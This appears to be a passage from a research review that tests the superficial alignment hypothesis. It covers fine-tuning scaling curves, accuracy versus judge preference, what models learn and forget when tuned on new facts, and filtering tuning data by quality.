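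*SFT-TA* (2025) reports an even earlier plateau. The study tuned models to find the main themes in a text and scored them by win rate. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, and going up to 900 mainly reduced the variation between runs. However, the result comes from one specialised task and a less than tenfold range of sizes, over which a slow logarithmic rise would be hard to see.

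### Loss curves and the tuning method

Other researchers fit curves to prediction loss rather than accuracy. Loss can register small improvements that don't yet change any answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained their own models of 1 to 16 billion parameters at Google and tuned them on translation and summarization. Their formula is

L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E.

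L is the loss after tuning, D is again the number of tuning examples, and X is another quantity the team varied, such as model size or the amount of pretraining data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as X and D grow, and A sets the scale. E is the part of the loss that no amount of data removes, so this formula has a built-in limit, unlike the power law for accuracy. For each point, the team averaged three runs on different random subsets, and they tested the fits on large sizes they had left out.

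The fits mostly predicted those sizes well, but they did badly for the 16-billion-parameter model on English-to-Chinese translation with two of the three tuning methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to problems in that model's pretraining and partly to having only four model sizes to fit. The accuracy curves for Llama and Mistral have about as many points.

The exponent β depended on how much of the model the tuning could change. Full tuning updates every weight. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and prompt tuning trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input.

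| β | English to German | English to Chinese | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.087 |
| LoRA | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

With full tuning on English to German, doubling the data removed about 10% of the reducible loss (the part above E). With LoRA on English to Chinese, it removed less than 2%. Someone who tuned only with LoRA might conclude that the model had little left to learn from the data, when the real limit was the method. The comparison is imperfect because full tuning used between 100,000 and 25 million examples, while the other two methods used 8,000 to 100,000. None of these ranges includes the 1,000 examples of the original hypothesis.

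In all nine combinations of task and method, the exponents for model size and for pretraining data were larger than β. For English-to-German translation with full tuning, doubling model size removed about 30% of the reducible loss, and doubling the pretraining data removed about 14%. This supports the view that the base model matters most, although doubling the pretraining data meant adding tens of billions of tokens or more.

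Later work has not produced a general law. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a separate curve for each subject area, in which loss falls quickly at first and then flattens out towards a minimum. The paper presents this shape as consistent with both LIMA's success on few examples and the continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Because the shape does fit both results, it can't decide between the two sides on its own.

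According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), post-training has no single scaling law because too many things vary at once, including whether data is counted in examples or tokens. Its datasets differed by a factor of about 20 in training tokens for the same number of examples. Switching units within one dataset does not change b if the average example length stays constant, but it does change a, which affects any comparison between tasks "at 1,000 examples". Measurements are also scarce. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) built a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws and left out the scaling law for supervised fine-tuning because it had too little data.

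### What a rising curve says about the source of an ability

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". They base this partly on an analysis of errors, in which reasoning mistakes kept falling after formatting mistakes had levelled off. The mathematics results are strong evidence against saturation, since several groups found the same thing with different models and data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the ceiling can take a lot of tuning, but they dispute that this shows where the ability comes from, since eliciting an existing ability can also be slow.

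The curves give defenders of the hypothesis some support. Within the range of the data, the curves for different base models never crossed: the model that was better at a task with few examples was still better with many. This could be because tuning draws on abilities from pretraining, or because a better base model learns new things faster. The second explanation is closer to the view of Raghavendra and colleagues, who write that pretraining prepares a model to learn.

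The prompting scores from Yuan and colleagues are more informative. Llama-2-70B solved 56.8% of the problems with eight examples in its prompt, but only 27.4% after tuning on 234 examples and 52.8% after tuning on 467. The first 30 points or so of the rise in its learning curve only bring it up to what the base model could already do, so they can't be new mathematical ability. Raghavendra and colleagues left solved examples out of their test prompts to isolate the effect of tuning, so their curves lack this baseline, and some of the rise in them may also reflect ability the base model already had.

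Yuan and colleagues also raised scores without adding any problems. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem from each tuned model, kept the correct ones that used different calculations, and tuned the base model again on these and the original solutions. LLaMA-7B's tuning set grew to about 47,000 examples, and the model's score rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A tuned version of the same model wrote all the added solutions, so the gain probably came from making existing abilities more reliable. The 33-billion-parameter model did not improve with the same method, perhaps because its solutions were less varied.

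In a later post, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra takes a position closer to the defenders'. He writes that many of a base model's capabilities are hidden and hard to use, so it is difficult to tell whether the model has learned them. In his account, a little fine-tuning gives a model the style of step-by-step reasoning, and further fine-tuning is useful but adds little for the resources it takes.

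Llama-2-7B's results are harder for defenders of the hypothesis to explain. The model solved 14.6% of the problems with eight examples in its prompt and 41.6% after tuning on the full set of 7,473 worked solutions, so the prompted result doesn't show where most of the final score came from. The 27-point gain could be ability that eight examples were too few to bring out, or mathematics that the model learned during tuning. Sampling the base model many times on each problem would help distinguish these explanations.

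## Choosing evaluations that separate style from task ability

The learning curves in the previous section plot the number of correct answers, while most of the evidence for LIMA came from people choosing between two responses. The two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy against preference

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task they were going to test. They measured both models' accuracy and had GPT-4o choose between the models' responses, using the same question that LIMA's annotators had answered.

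| | Accuracy, LIMA-tuned | Accuracy, task-tuned | Judge prefers LIMA-tuned | Judge prefers task-tuned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The judge preferred the more accurate model on multi-hop questions but almost never on mathematics, although that model solved three times as many mathematics problems. The judge's shares for mathematics add up to 98.84%, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 1.16%, but it is too small to change the result.

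If the judge saw the same responses that produced the accuracy scores, it preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems, or more than 200 of them. The accuracies differ by 31.8 points, so the task-tuned model was right and the other model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. The judge chose the task-tuned model or called a tie on at most 15.6% of all problems, even counting the missing share.

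The format of the responses probably explains much of this. The task-tuned model had learned to write each step as a question, two asterisks and a calculation, and to end with four hash marks and a number. A program can read that easily, but it is an odd reply to a person. The judge also had no answer key and was choosing the answer that "best satisfies" the user. The best models of mid-2024 scored above 95% on GSM8K, so GPT-4o could probably have found most of the mistakes if its instructions had told it to solve the problem first. It is less clear why the two measures agreed on multi-hop questions, though it may have helped that the responses there read more like ordinary prose.

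Measured accuracy also depends on the format of the response. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used program that marks GSM8K by comparing the last number in the response with the correct answer. A model that solves the problem and then adds an unrelated remark containing another number gets no credit. The program's default limit of 256 tokens also cut off some models in the middle of a solution, so the team raised it to 1,000. LIMA's examples teach long, discursive answers, which makes both problems more likely. The LIMA-tuned model's 14.7% may therefore understate its mathematical ability.

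### The base model with solved examples

As with FLAN, putting solved examples in the base model's prompt helps show how much of a gain from tuning comes only from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues say the standard for GSM8K is five random examples from the training set. Raghavendra and colleagues used none, so only their untuned models had to guess the format.

Meta tested several base models on GSM8K for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The table compares the base models' scores with the fitted curves for the tuned models.

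| | Tuned on 1,000 examples | Tuned on 7,500 examples | Base model in Meta's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 49% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 62% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69% | 86% | 83.7% |

In a separate test with 16 solved examples in the prompt, the two Llama models scored 60.0% and 83.0%, close to their scores in the table. With 1,000 tuning examples, all three models still scored well below their base models. Even with the full training set, the Llama models scored only a few points above their base models, and Mistral scored below its base model.

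These figures weaken the argument that the rising curves show new mathematical ability, since nearly all of the rise is within what the base models could already reach. But they do not support the claim that a small tuning set saturates performance, because the models still needed thousands of examples to do without a prompt what they could already do with a prompt.

The comparison is rough because the two teams tested differently. Raghavendra and colleagues chose words partly at random and applied a penalty for repetition, which may hurt solutions that must repeat a number from one line to the next. Their tuned models might have scored higher under Meta's settings. The base scores could also be too high if the models had seen the test problems in pretraining. Meta found that 41% of GSM8K overlapped with Llama 3's training text, but estimated that this added nothing to the 8-billion-parameter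 model's score and 0.1 points to the larger one's. The concern is greater for Mistral, because nearly every Mistral model did worse on GSM1k, the 1,205 new problems Zhang and colleagues wrote to match GSM8K, than on the original.

A better design tests both the base model and the tuned model with and without solved examples, using the same evaluation software. Suppose the base model scores 10% without examples and 55% with them, while the tuned model scores 54% and 56%. Tuning has then done almost nothing beyond replacing the examples in the prompt. If the tuned model scores 70% both with and without examples, the extra 15 points could come from new ability or from existing ability that the examples didn't bring out, as with Llama-2-7B's gain on GSM8K. The LIMA-tuned model should be tested the same way. If it scored about 55% with solved examples, its 14.7% would mostly reflect format.

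### Sorting the wrong answers by type

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for the source of the gains in the mistakes themselves:

1. They tested the base model and versions of it tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set.
2. They collected every wrong answer.
3. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for errors of format, calculation and reasoning, using a separate prompt for each. (For multi-hop questions it checked only format and reasoning.) One answer could have several types of error.
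4. They plotted the number of errors of each type against the size of the tuning set.

Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling. For Llama-3-8B in mathematics, reasoning errors correlated closely with total wrong answers, with an r² of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for format errors. (An r² of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line.) On multi-hop questions, r² was 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for format errors. The paper takes this as a sign that better reasoning drives the gains.

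The correlations aren't enough to support that conclusion, because the gap between 0.98 and 0.93 is small and each figure appears to be based on only four models. The invented numbers below show what can happen with so few points.

| Tuning examples | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 7,500 | r² with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,250 | 850 | 700 | 500 | |
| Format errors | 900 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.83 |
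| Reasoning errors | 1,125 | 765 | 630 | 450 | 1.00 |

Format errors almost disappear after 100 examples, but they still correlate strongly with the total because the untuned model is far from the other three models on both format errors and total errors. Reasoning errors make up 90% of the wrong answers in each column. A judge that randomly labeled nine in ten wrong answers as reasoning errors would produce nearly the same row and a nearly perfect correlation with the total.

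GPT-4o produced all the labels. In mathematics, the prompt for reasoning errors stated that the response was incorrect, but the prompt for format errors did not. This may have made GPT-4o more likely to find fault with the reasoning. People could label a few hundred of the answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to check how reliable the counts are.

The timing of the errors is better evidence than the correlations. If few format errors remain after 100 examples, removing them can't explain why accuracy keeps rising over thousands more. But this holds only for format as the prompts defined it. On multi-hop questions, a response that went straight to the final answer counted as a format error. Writing out the steps may allow a model to reach the right answer, so learning this "format" could improve its reasoning.

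An experimenter can test whether format causes failures by correcting the format and marking the answers again. Zhang and colleagues did this for some of their models by having people extract answers that the program had missed, and their main findings hardly changed. Repeating this for each size of tuning set would show how many answers were marked wrong only because of their format.

### Imitating ChatGPT

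The conflict between accuracy and preference was already visible in 2023. Several groups had tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the tuned models came close to ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of tuning data, most of it from conversations that users posted online.

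In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But more imitation data did not raise these ratings further, and the tuned models did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and coding. Using a larger base model did improve the results.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the version tuned on the most imitation data 81%, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content entirely wrong. Crowd workers without special knowledge could easily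 miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so replacing people with a model would not have exposed the problem.

Gudibande and colleagues also tuned models on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about people, places and works with Wikipedia entries.

| Tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
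| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The team presents the last row as evidence that imitating one narrow behavior works much better than imitating everything. But the test gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer, which favors a model that replies "1988" over one that replies with a paragraph. Tuning on conversations trains a model to write paragraphs, while tuning on the short questions trains it to answer in a few words. So both the drop and the gain may be partly due to changes in format, and we can't tell from the scores how much.

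The study by Gudibande and colleagues supports the superficial alignment hypothesis but undermines much of the evidence for it. They conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get the model to use them. They reached this view because they found that preference ratings had misled them, and Zhou and colleagues relied on such ratings for LIMA.

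Jha and colleagues found that LIMA's examples won with GPT-4 as judge but lost on 34 benchmarks. In one case, the benchmarks were the less sensitive measure. MPT-30B did as well on them when tuned on 1,000 random examples from a large set as when tuned on the full set. But GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the full-set model in 60.7% of comparisons and to the 1,000-example model in 79.5%, so tuning on the full set had changed something that the benchmarks did not detect. The difference may have been in style, since the LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points. The team did not compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, and GPT-4 could not declare a tie.

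Later work on reasoning makes the line between style and ability harder to draw. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) examines a model tuned on solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The tuned model used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 did. The paper suggests that the model had copied R1's style of reasoning, and that this style is more effective. Copying the habit of stopping to check a calculation can make an answer correct, which copying a chatbot's lists does not do. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment changes is a small set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

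For such models, an experimenter can measure resemblance and accuracy separately. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) records how many tokens a model uses on each problem, then compares this pattern with the teacher model's and with the time people need for the same problems. A student that matched its teacher's pattern without gaining accuracy would have learned only the style of reasoning.

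### Checking the judge

Preference tests are still needed for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. Before relying on one, an experimenter should find out how much the judge rewards style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) includes prompts that tell a model to rewrite a response in another style, for example as briefly as possible, without changing its meaning or correcting its errors. If the rewrite keeps the content intact, any consistent preference the judge shows between the two versions must come from style.

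The same method can make a comparison between two tuned models fairer. The experimenter rewrites both models' responses in one style and has the judge compare them again. If one model's win rate falls from 84% to 50%, style accounted for its lead. As a reverse check, the experimenter can put errors into well-presented answers and count how often the judge notices them.

### Matching each claim to an evaluation

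Raghavendra and colleagues divided the hypothesis into three claims. The table uses those claims but splits the one about style in two, because its parts need different evidence.

| Claim | Evaluation | Control | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining | Questions about facts more recent than the pretraining data, with credit for a right answer in any wording | The base model on the same questions, with solved examples on other facts | The tuned model answers correctly and the base model can't |
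| Post-training is largely about style | A judge's preferences before and after rewriting both responses in one style | An original response against its own rewritten version | Most of the preference remains once the styles match |
| Post-training teaches no new capabilities | New problems with answers that a program or a person can check | The base model with solved examples, then with many attempts per problem | The tuned model solves problems that the base model doesn't reach either way |
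| A small number of examples saturates performance | The same accuracy test at every size of tuning set | Each model with and without solved examples in its prompt | Accuracy keeps rising with more data in both conditions |

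## Testing whether tuning adds facts the base model lacked

To test the claim that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, an experimenter can tune one copy of a base model on facts it already has and another copy on facts it lacks, then measure what each copy learns and forgets. The main difficulty is establishing that the base model lacks a fact.

### Finding facts the model does not know

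One method uses events from after the model's cutoff, the date when its pretraining data ends. For a test they call Facts100, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of Llama-3-8B. Meta (2024) gives the same date in its model card, but outsiders can't check it against the 15 trillion tokens of training data.

The dates of the events also need checking. One event in the paper is that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The full-year result came after the cutoff, but the song was released that January and was already a hit by March, so a model could guess the answer. An experimenter should drop any event that the model can answer questions about before being taught it. Llama-3-70B would need newer events, since Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023.

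Another method is to ask the base model the same question many times. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to a Google base model, PaLM 2-S, in ten prompts with different solved examples. For each prompt, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely word at each step and 16 more by random sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question.

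| Category | Share of questions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | The likeliest answer is right with all ten prompts |
| Maybe known | 23% | The likeliest answer is right with some prompts |
| Weakly known | 17% | The likeliest answer is always wrong, but a random sample is right |
| Unknown | 36% | All 170 answers are wrong |

A fact can be present in a model that fails to produce it in 170 attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruct models. On average, every answer was wrong for 56% of the questions. These included 9% of all questions, for which a linear probe of the model's internal activations ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones. By these averages, the model contained about a sixth of the facts it never produced in 1,000 attempts.

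Context can also bring out a fact that a plain question does not. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the part of a Wikipedia article that leads up to a fact and tested whether they could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models supplied 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions on 25–33% of them. The standard was strict, since a model had to handle four questions about each fact, two of them reversed. But if tuning raised the score on such facts, an experimenter could easily mistake better recall for new knowledge, so recent events and invented facts are safer to test with.

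### Teaching a model 100 news events

Raghavendra and colleagues wrote two questions for each event in Facts100. For example, one event is that "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question is which artist had the most streamed song that year. The two-step question is who that artist's father is, so the model has to recall the event and then use it.

They compared the base model with a version already tuned on multi-hop questions from before the cutoff. The responses in that tuning data stated the relevant fact and then reasoned from it. To teach the events, they tuned both models on the direct questions, with responses that gave the event and the answer. In a separate test, they skipped this tuning and put the event in the prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 questions of each type the models got right, as graded by GPT-4o.

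| | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the events | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after tuning are weak evidence of usable knowledge because the test questions are also the training prompts, so a model can answer them by repeating a memorized response. When the researchers trained the base model on the event descriptions alone, without the questions, it scored only 35 on the direct questions and 16 on the two-step ones.

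The two-step questions are a better test because they were not in the tuning data. The base model's rise from 12 to 37 could partly come from learning the answer format, but the reasoning-tuned model had already learned the format and still rose from 27 to 55. This second rise is the best evidence in the experiment that tuning added facts the model could use. It is about four standard errors, so 100 questions are enough to detect it.

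These results are not enough to support the paper's further conclusion that tuning on reasoning helps a model learn new facts. The reasoning-tuned model scored higher than the base model after both were tuned on the events, but it was already ahead before that. On two-step questions, tuning on the events raised its score by 28 points and the base model's by 25, a difference well within sampling error. On direct questions, the base model gained more (57 points against 49).

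When the prompt contains the relevant event, the score measures how well a model uses a fact, because its weights don't need to store it. Even then, the base model got only 49 direct questions right. Tuning it on LIMA's examples, which contain none of these events, raised its scores with the event in the prompt to 58 and 48. Some of the gap between the base model and the reasoning-tuned one therefore probably comes from learning to answer questions in general.

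### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Tuning on new facts can also damage a model's existing knowledge. To measure this, Gekhman and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of a fixed size, about six times as large as LIMA's tuning set, and varied the share of facts unknown to the model. The test questions covered other facts, so correct answers had to come from pretraining, and a falling score meant that the model was giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Researchers call such invented answers hallucinations.

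The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with facts it already knew. Its score on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the tuning set made almost no difference to the score. After 50 passes the model had fitted all the examples, and including the unknown ones lowered its score.

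Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula for test accuracy in percent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k is the number of known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the tuning set, and u is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives a gain of 3.65 points from fitting all the known examples, then a loss of 4.15 from fitting all the unknown ones. In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

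Accuracy fell most when every tuning example was unknown to the base model. Between early stopping and the end of training, accuracy on the facts the base model knew best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". With half the set relabelled, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, and this accuracy did not fall with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% without relabelling. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%.

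Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining but that tuning teaches more than style or format. As part of their evidence, they report that a model tuned only on "highly known" facts correctly answered 60.1% of the "maybe known" test questions, while one tuned on "maybe known" facts correctly answered 69.9%. The superficial alignment hypothesis could still be right that the knowledge came from pretraining, since tuning may only have made the model better at recalling it, but better recall is hard to describe as a change of style.

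### Why new facts cause invented answers

The experiment used a single model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) got similar results with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They tuned each model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned about 95% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. Accuracy did not fall like this when the tuning set contained only known facts.

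One explanation is that tuning a model to state facts it lacked may also train it to guess on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues favor this explanation, partly because tuning on unknown facts about places' locations also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Another explanation is interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs similar facts already in the model.

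Kaplan and colleagues tested the explanations by teaching the model which country each invented place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 points for codes. With a million facts, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes.

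These results favor interference, since the model learned to state the same number of unfamiliar facts in both conditions. But a weaker form of the habit explanation could still be true, because a model can easily distinguish a code from a place name and may have learned to guess only when the input contains a code. The experiment also covered only one type of fact and can't explain why the harm spread to unrelated questions in the earlier study.

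A model can learn new facts without forgetting many old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tuned the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy. They then added the unknown facts and penalised the model whenever its word probabilities drifted from the copy's. Forgetting of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. *MixSD* (2026) reports that forgetting also falls when the training responses are closer to what the base model itself would write.

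### Training on answers that conflict with the model's beliefs

Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested whether correct answers are better training data than answers the model already believes. They used multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and tuned four base models on three sets of equal size:

- questions the base model got right, with the correct answers;
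- questions it got wrong, with the correct answers;
- the same questions it got wrong, with its own wrong answers.

Models tuned on their own wrong answers outscored those tuned on the corrections by an average of 5 points on new questions from the same datasets and 7 points on other subjects. Both tuning sets contained the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the result.

This result seems to show that teaching new facts is worse than teaching false ones, but tuning may instead have taught the model to avoid its first choice, because that choice is always wrong in the set with corrections. This habit would lower its score on any question it could have answered correctly. After this tuning, one model scored 29% on a history test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

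Two other results fit both explanations. Performance improved when Ren and colleagues put the missing knowledge in the training prompts, which gave the models a basis for choosing the correct option. Training on a mixture of corrections and the model's own answers also often worked better than training on its own answers alone. The study did not test whether the models remembered the corrections, so it is evidence about damage to old knowledge, not about whether tuning can add new knowledge.

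### Unknown facts in ordinary tuning data

Real tuning sets mix facts the base model has with facts it lacks, often in the same response. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split responses from a set of crowd-written conversations into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, already had the knowledge behind each one. They wrote five questions per claim with another model's help and had the base model answer each question twice. By their standard, it had the knowledge for 79.4% of the claims that required factual knowledge.

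They then made three tuning sets with the same prompts but different shares of known claims. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows the results when the tuned models wrote short biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the tuning set | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
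| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Raising the share of known claims in the tuning data from half to all removed about 62% of the unsupported statements, but also 37% of the supported ones. Much of the improvement came from the model refusing to write about people it knew little about. All three models were tuned on the same number of refusals, so that number can't explain why only one refused often. A likely reason is that only the set without unknown claims consistently showed refusals when the model lacked knowledge.

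Raising the share of known claims from zero to half made almost no difference to accuracy, whereas the question-answering study found a steady linear effect. The responses also contained fewer claims when that share was lower. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one base model.

### How much of the claim survives

The claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining is false if read strictly. Kaplan and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach a small model up to a million facts like "Bergadena is in Greece." Bergadena does not exist, so no pretraining corpus could have contained that fact. Results on the two-step questions in Facts100 suggest that a model can also use some of what it learns through fine-tuning.

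But none of these experiments contradicts the original hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. Learning some facts in tuning does not teach a model other facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, no tuning set raised accuracy on unknown test facts above 3.2%, even after 50 passes. So when a tuned model correctly states a fact that was not in its tuning data, and that it could not guess or work out, it almost certainly learned that fact in pretraining.

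## Filtering examples by quality and changing where they come from

Becker and colleagues filtered their tuning data according to the knowledge already in the base model. Most filters instead score every example in a large pool for quality and keep the best. When a model tuned on a small filtered subset performs as well as one tuned on the whole pool, the discarded examples apparently added little, which seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the model tuned on the subset may have done well for other reasons, such as the subset having longer responses or resembling the test.

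### Ways to score an example

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else it may favor |
|---|---|---|
| A model's grade | A chat model rates each response, for example from 0 to 5 for accuracy | The grader's preferred style |
| Length | Count the tokens in the response | Wordiness |
| Difficulty | Measure how badly the base model predicts the response | Mistakes and very short responses |
| Similarity to the target task | Compare the model's internal activations on the example with those on sample test questions | The topic and format of the test |
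| Influence | Estimate how much training on the example would lower the loss on sample test questions | The same |

Influence relies on gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. After one small training step on example d with learning rate η, the loss on a validation example v changes by roughly

−η (∇L(v) · ∇L(d)).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and training on d lowers the loss on v. Both influence and similarity require sample questions from the target task, so they measure how useful an example is for that task rather than how good it is in general.

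### Grades and length

Many of Alpaca's 52,002 responses, which OpenAI's DaVinci003 wrote, are wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the responses for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on this subset and on the full set. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test sets, and the models tuned on the subset won on all four.

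The subset also beat 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so filtering worked better than only using less data. On standard benchmarks, the subset's advantage over the random examples was small. The 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the subset solved one more HumanEval problem than the model tuned on random examples. On MMLU it scored 38.8, compared with 36.9 for the random examples and 40.9 for the full set.

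Performance also kept improving past a thousand examples when the data was filtered. Models tuned on all 9,000 filtered examples did better than those tuned on 3,000 or 6,000, and about 6,000 were needed to match the full unfiltered set. The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It kept 85 of 718 coding examples, while a random sample the size of the filtered set would have kept about 127, and the model tuned on filtered data had no advantage in coding.

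*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler rule and kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B tuned on these examples to a model tuned on LIMA's for 46.3% of prompts, and preferred the LIMA model for 28.3%. The long-response model also beat a model tuned on all of Alpaca and one tuned on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest. Yet ChatGPT had given most of the longest examples a grade of only 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus cutoff. The two filters choose almost entirely different examples, and both produce better models than the full set does, so high grades can't explain both results.

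In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several measures for selecting examples. They selected 6,000 examples at a time from one of two pools, tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection, and had GPT-4 grade its MT-Bench answers out of 10. The stronger pool had 300,000 examples, mostly written by ChatGPT. The weaker pool had 100,000 from Alpaca, FLAN and two sets written by people.

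| Selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's direct grade | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Learned quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Learned complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |

Selecting examples by ChatGPT's direct grades did worse than choosing at random. ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar grades, and to save money the researchers had it grade only 50,000 examples from each pool. Selecting by perplexity failed because the responses that are hardest to predict are usually very short. For the learned quality score, the researchers had ChatGPT improve each response five times and rank the six versions, then trained a small model to predict the resulting scores. This score became part of DEITA, a set of models that match or beat open models tuned on over ten times as much data.

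In the weaker pool, taking the longest responses did almost as well as using the learned quality score. A random subset of the stronger pool beat every filter on the weaker one, so the pool mattered more than the filter. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of diversity measures, Liu and colleagues report 4.34 for 6,000 random examples from the weaker pool, more than half a point below the figure above.

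### Shared preferences and controls

In the main AlpaGasus experiment, OpenAI's models wrote the responses, filtered them and judged the results. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 both score confident responses higher, for example, filtering with ChatGPT keeps those responses and the tuned model learns to imitate their tone. Its win rate under GPT-4 then rises even if its answers are no more accurate.

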